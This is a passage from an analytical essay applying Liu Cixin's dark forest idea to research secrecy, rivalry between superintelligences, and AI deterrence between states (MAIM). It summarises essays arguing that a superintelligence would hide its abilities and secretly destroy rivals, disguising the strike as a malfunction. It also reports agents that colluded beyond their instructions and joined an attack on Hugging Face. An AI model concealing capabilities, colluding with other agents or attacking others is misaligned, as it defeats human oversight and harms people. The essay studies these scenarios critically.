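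Some mathematicians were unhappy that OpenAI's solution needed an outside force, which *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls a "controversial loophole". On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper on blowup with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's reason for releasing it unpolished: "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting". The proof relies on a numerical calculation that the pair had not released when Faisal wrote, but they had published its cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let anyone check that the file they release is the one they already had. Whatever their reason for holding the file back, a hash lets researchers establish priority without giving rivals anything to use.

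### Does hiding work?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks everyone who produces ideas is now in this position. In *Culture becomes a dark forest*, a September 2026 essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he writes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had in a sense been hunting Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who worked in the open, until OpenAI "started hunting the hunters". He expects the same to happen to people who write novels, apps and scientific papers, because a single prompt can produce a version almost as good as the one they are struggling to finish. He advises becoming a "wallfacer", after the characters in Liu's novel who keep their plans in their heads because the aliens can observe everything else.

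One of Hoel's readers describes building a calculator for a new game. Within days of the game's release, somebody else had used AI to make the same thing. The reader points out that nobody needed to copy anything. Hiding the idea wouldn't have helped, because it was obvious to anyone who played the game.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that now that AI can solve so many problems, the scarce resource is knowing which ones are promising, and even a rumour can give that away. A company can then "flatten" a problem before the people who found it have developed it properly. Tao worries that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) reposted, he adds that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Three days after his warning, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed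 *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that AI companies' push to use open problems as a benchmark is harming mathematics.

The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, is less gloomy, although he complains that the more than 700 papers OpenAI released in October violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution. He writes that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. If he is right, good problems will not run out soon. That addresses Tao's concern about scarcity more than his concern about secrecy, since researchers might still hide the problems they care about most.

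The Navier–Stokes dispute gives only mixed support for hiding ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept quiet, but a vague and partly wrong rumour still started a race. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published for years and have received much of the credit, even though others finished the problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, considers them the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Publishing protects a developed idea fairly well because it records who had it and when. Tao's warning applies better to an early hunch, since mentioning it earns little credit but may show a competitor where to look.

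Fear also made Buckmaster and Alpöge publish sooner, in September and again in November. This differs from Liu's dark forest, where a civilization can never make itself safer by announcing its location.

### Sniped or annoyed

Hoel had come across the older idea of the internet as a dark forest and didn't think much of it. In a dark forest, he writes, you should feel "sniped", "not annoyed by slop". The two versions do involve different dangers:

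| | Leaving the public internet | Hiding ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides | People who used to post in public | Researchers, programmers and writers with unfinished work |
| How others detect them | Public posts and tracking | Early drafts, rumours and possibly prompts |
| What the strike is | Harassment, manipulation or unwanted advertising | Copying the work or finishing it first |
| What the striker gains | Attention, money or data | Credit, customers or publicity |

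Slop reaches everyone who uses the public internet, even people who never post, so staying silent doesn't protect anyone from it. Silence can protect an idea, because a competitor has to learn of it first, just as Liu's hunters have to find their target. Hoel is right about that difference, but he is unfair to the older version, since online mobs also single people out and some of Kissane's examples are far worse than annoying. Hoel's own example is also less like sniping than it sounds. By OpenAI's account, the rumour led the company to work on every open prize problem at once, and it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved the Euler problem.

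Liu's hunters shoot because the target might one day kill them, but trolls have no such fear of the people they harass. Someone who copies an idea wants what the victim has, and is more like the bots that copy Ethereum transactions. Two AI companies racing for the same proof need only fear that the other will finish first, and the loser can go on to another problem. On the day in November when Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

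## AI races and AI agents that might hide or strike first

In two other uses of Liu's image, the attacker does fear what the other side may become. One is about AI systems that might hide from or attack each other. The other is about countries and companies racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

| | AI systems | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides | A superintelligence that fears other superintelligences | A country whose AI project a rival might sabotage |
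| How others detect them | The resources it gathers, or traces of its intrusions | Spies, satellites and inspections |
| What the strike is | Destroying every copy of the rival | Sabotage, from tampering with an AI's training to firing missiles at data centres |
| What the striker gains | The removal of a possible threat | A delay to a project that might have let the rival dominate |

### One superintelligence or many

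The venture capitalist Albert Wenger thinks the world would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. His post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), on his blog Continuations, responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Wenger points out that the original Manhattan Project leaked. The Soviet Union got the bomb too, and once two countries had it, starting a nuclear war became suicidal.

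Wenger expects superintelligences to restrain each other in a similar way. Any that tried to dominate would risk being destroyed by the others, so each would stay "dark", by which he means gathering too few resources to attract attention. He grants that a group of them might unite against humanity instead.

*The Silent War*, a 2025 essay that A. Nobody posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion. The first superintelligence would secretly map a rival's hardware and backups, wait until it could destroy them all at once, and disguise the attack as a technical failure. Alliances wouldn't last, because a single AI built to hunt the others would force all of them to strike first. The winner would then turn on humans, because they might build another rival. The essay offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, since a machine with no threats left might switch itself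 off and leave a silent planet.

The two arguments differ on whether anyone could respond after an attack. Wenger assumes that other superintelligences would notice a bid for domination and punish it. The writer A. Nobody assumes that the strike is complete and untraceable. If so, having many superintelligences makes little difference, because the attacker can destroy them one at a time.

Readers of the essay doubted that an attack could be both perfect and secret. To be certain of destroying a rival, an AI would have to break into the rival's systems beforehand, which the rival might detect. Destroying offline backups might require physical attacks, which people would notice. A weaker AI that expected a stronger one to wait for the perfect moment would also benefit from attacking early to disrupt the stronger AI's preparations. One reader added that, by the same reasoning, the United States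 should have bombed the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

The essay's author replied that people might see the damage without knowing who caused it, and that an AI would not risk an imperfect attack because failure would probably mean its own destruction. Nuclear war harms even the winner, whereas a war between AIs would do the winner almost no harm. But the danger of a failed attack is a reason for restraint, and sabotage would harm an AI that depends on power stations and chip factories.

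The essay's claim that one rogue AI would end all cooperation, even if 99% of AIs preferred to cooperate, is also too strong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a particular rival will strike. By Ou's strike threshold, striking first is safer only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time, even if it has no drawback except the risk of failure. So the argument depends on the near-perfect strike that the essay's readers questioned. It is also hard to test, because the essay predicts unexplained failures of advanced AI systems but adds that the attacker would make them look ordinary.

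Wenger's hope has a different problem. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other exists and can retaliate. If every superintelligence hides, an ambitious newcomer sees nobody who might punish it. In Liu's novel and in one of Ou's simulations, the strong also destroy the weak, so a superintelligence that limited its own growth might only make itself an easier target for a larger rival.

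Both arguments assume that a superintelligence could conceal its abilities. Bogna Konior, whose theory of the internet treats visibility itself as dangerous, considers concealment as a measure of intelligence in the chapter *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*. The invading aliens in Liu's trilogy display their thoughts openly and are surprised to learn that "think" and "say" are different words for humans. Konior suggests that human intelligence may lie in deciding what to disclose and what to keep secret. This is hard to use as a test for machines because a machine that conceals its abilities perfectly looks the same as one with nothing to conceal.

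### Parties that nobody has found

A superintelligence that could destroy a rival completely would still need to know whether a third was watching. Dam calls this situation an open roster, meaning that no party can know it has found everyone who might act. Dam's theorem covers any agent in this position, including civilizations and AI agents on an open network.

In the model, an agent has found another nearby and must choose a course: attack it, cooperate with it, or do neither. The agent wants to survive as long as possible. Time passes in a first step and $n$ later steps, and the agent compares courses by the number of steps it expects to live to see. Three more quantities matter:

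- $a$ is the chance that the agent survives a step in which nobody attacks it.
- $m$ is how many more steps the best course gives than the alternative, if no unseen party acts.
- $w$ is the probability the agent gives to an unseen party acting, whether by attacking it, helping it, or attacking the party it has found.

Unseen parties might attack the agent after the course that looked best and protect it after the alternative. In the worst case this puts the best course behind by almost $a(n-1)$ steps, because the agent loses up to $a$ of a step in each of $n-1$ steps. With probability $1-w$ nobody unseen acts and the agent gains $m$. With probability $w$ it may lose almost $a(n-1)$. The gain outweighs the worst possible loss as long as

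$$w \le \frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

Advice based only on the party the agent has found remains best at or below this threshold, whatever the agent believes about the others. Above the threshold, the alternative is better under some beliefs, unless the agent knows that the alternative would destroy it.

Dam's example is an agent that has found a neighbour it knows to be hostile. The neighbour will attack in every later step, and each attack is 99% likely to succeed. The agent's own strikes succeed 90% of the time, and $a$ is 0.9. With two later steps, the agent is certain to see the first step and has a 90% chance of seeing the second, whatever it does. Its chance of seeing the third is about 73% if it strikes and less than 1% if it does nothing. The difference gives $m = 0.722$. Since $n = 2$, $a(n-1)$ is 0.9, and the threshold is

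$$\frac{0.722}{0.722 + 0.9} \approx 0.445$$

So even against a known aggressor, the case for striking holds under every belief only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 44.5%. This threshold falls to 39.8% over six later steps and 3.9% over two hundred, mostly because the calculation allows for unseen helpers who could make the agent almost certain to survive. If nobody would help, the threshold stays at about 47% over all three periods.

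Distance also matters because it delays responses. If no unseen party could respond before the fifth of six later steps, the threshold would rise from 39.8% to 76.8%. Civilizations light-years apart may have that kind of delay, although they can never be sure they haven't missed someone nearby. AI agents on a computer network could respond almost at once, so an attacker would be much less able to ignore parties it hasn't found.

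The theorem places the same kind of limit on advice to cooperate or do nothing, so it doesn't recommend restraint. Above the threshold, striking may still be best, depending on what the unseen parties are like. Dam constructs a case in which attacking makes the agent safer from others. The attack reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A strong enemy is then less sure that the agent will still be there, and picks another target. As a result, the agent can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven steps instead of 1.97.

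This leaves both essays incomplete. A. Nobody's essay can't justify a first strike from facts about the target alone. Wenger's needs a reason to think hidden superintelligences would punish an aggressor rather than ignore it or attack a peaceful superintelligence.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents found one another and cooperated instead of hiding, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had set the agents to work independently, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and many joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The agents came from one developer and were working on the same test, so their behavior is weak evidence of how strangers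 would treat each other.

### Reading the novel as strategy

Luke Herrington applies Liu's novel to relations between countries in *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin’s The Dark Forest* (2026). He thinks military planners should choose the novel over the other two books in the trilogy because it turns deterrence from a theory of international politics into a universal law. Herrington equates the chain of suspicion with the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself alarm another. He also thinks the novel offers insight into Chinese strategic thought and may influence China's future leaders.

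Chenchen Zhang is more critical in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (2024), which describes Liu's cosmic sociology as an interstellar version of neorealism. This school of international relations also starts from supposedly self-evident assumptions, including that survival is a state's highest need and that states can never be sure of each other's intentions. If Zhang is right, the novel is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese outlook, because Western strategists have made the same assumptions for decades.

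Deterrence in the novel also works differently from the dark forest. Luo Ji's threat stops the invaders because the two sides know about each other and can communicate, and because a third party would destroy the invaders if he exposed them. Nobody can make such a threat to a civilization they haven't found. Herrington calls dark forest deterrence the only workable strategy for a weak state facing a great power, but a weak state on Earth has no hidden third party that would destroy its enemy.

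Some writers have adapted Liu's axioms to AI policy. In their version, states put security first and believe it depends on AI, which needs scarce resources such as chips. A country that shares its AI can't be sure that others will share theirs. Technological explosion becomes the possibility that an AI will start improving itself. Governments' belief that this might happen can drive the race even if it never does. The argument explains secrecy and export restrictions quite well, but countries usually withhold technology without attacking anyone.

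### How much rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. They reason that a country that builds superintelligence could dominate the others if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this should hesitate to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

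The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert tampering with an AI's training, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree on what each step means, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and opening them to inspection, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

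This deterrence depends on countries being able to see each other, while Liu's civilizations survive by staying hidden. Large AI projects are also difficult to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals could easily spot one by satellite. They add that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

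A country may find it easier to hide its project's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. A country that counted a rival's chips and data centres would miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and they would have a dozen or more laboratories to watch. Spying could itself provoke a conflict, particularly since information that helps a country monitor a rival can also help it catch up.

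Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be a serious mistake. A country could sabotage a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for a cloud computing service, or it could miss a real breakthrough. AI Frontiers adds that each side could decide to attack because it expects the other to attack out of fear. This is the closest the AI race comes to Liu's chain of suspicion. Anyone who fears sabotage also has a reason to make their project look less advanced than it is, which makes everyone's estimates less accurate.

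The think tank IAPS is less worried about speed. Its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects the move to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for China to notice that the United States was pulling ahead. IAPS accepts that an unexpected jump could catch China unawares, but thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about bursts, but it does less to answer the worry about false alarms, because a country with plenty of time can still misread what it sees.

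In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why such misreadings matter. He applies a model that political scientists use for ordinary wars to conflict between humans and AI. War destroys resources, so two sides can usually find a peaceful division that leaves both better off. Suppose they are fighting over 100 units, war would destroy 10 units of each side's resources, and their chances of winning are equal. Each expects to gain 40 from fighting, so both should prefer an even split. But if each is 70% confident of winning, each expects 60, and no division of 100 units can give both that much.

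A sudden shift in power can also prevent a deal. If one side will have a 90% chance of winning next year, it could then demand at least 80 units, leaving the other at most 20. The side that will be weaker does better by fighting now for an expected 40, unless it can trust the other to keep today's bargain. The shift plays the same role as Liu's technological explosion, but here it can lead to war even if neither side faces extermination. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they increase, which would address both causes of war.

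The first of the five conditions that Ou adds to Liu's axioms largely holds between the United States and China, since no higher authority could enforce an agreement between them. The second holds only in part. Inspectors can't read a government's intentions, but they can check a data centre, and what a country builds is some evidence of what it plans. The third fails completely, because messages take a fraction of a second and each side can respond to the other many times. AI Frontiers and IAPS disagree about whether the fourth, sudden jumps in ability, holds.

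The fifth condition is that striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival. Sabotaging a data centre would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so even a successful attack could bring nuclear retaliation. IAPS thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If that's right, a country that falls behind in AI may lose influence without facing destruction, and it has more reason to avoid starting a war than one of Liu's civilizations would. A government might still hope to get away with a small act of sabotage.

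People have considered preventive strikes against known rivals before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons.
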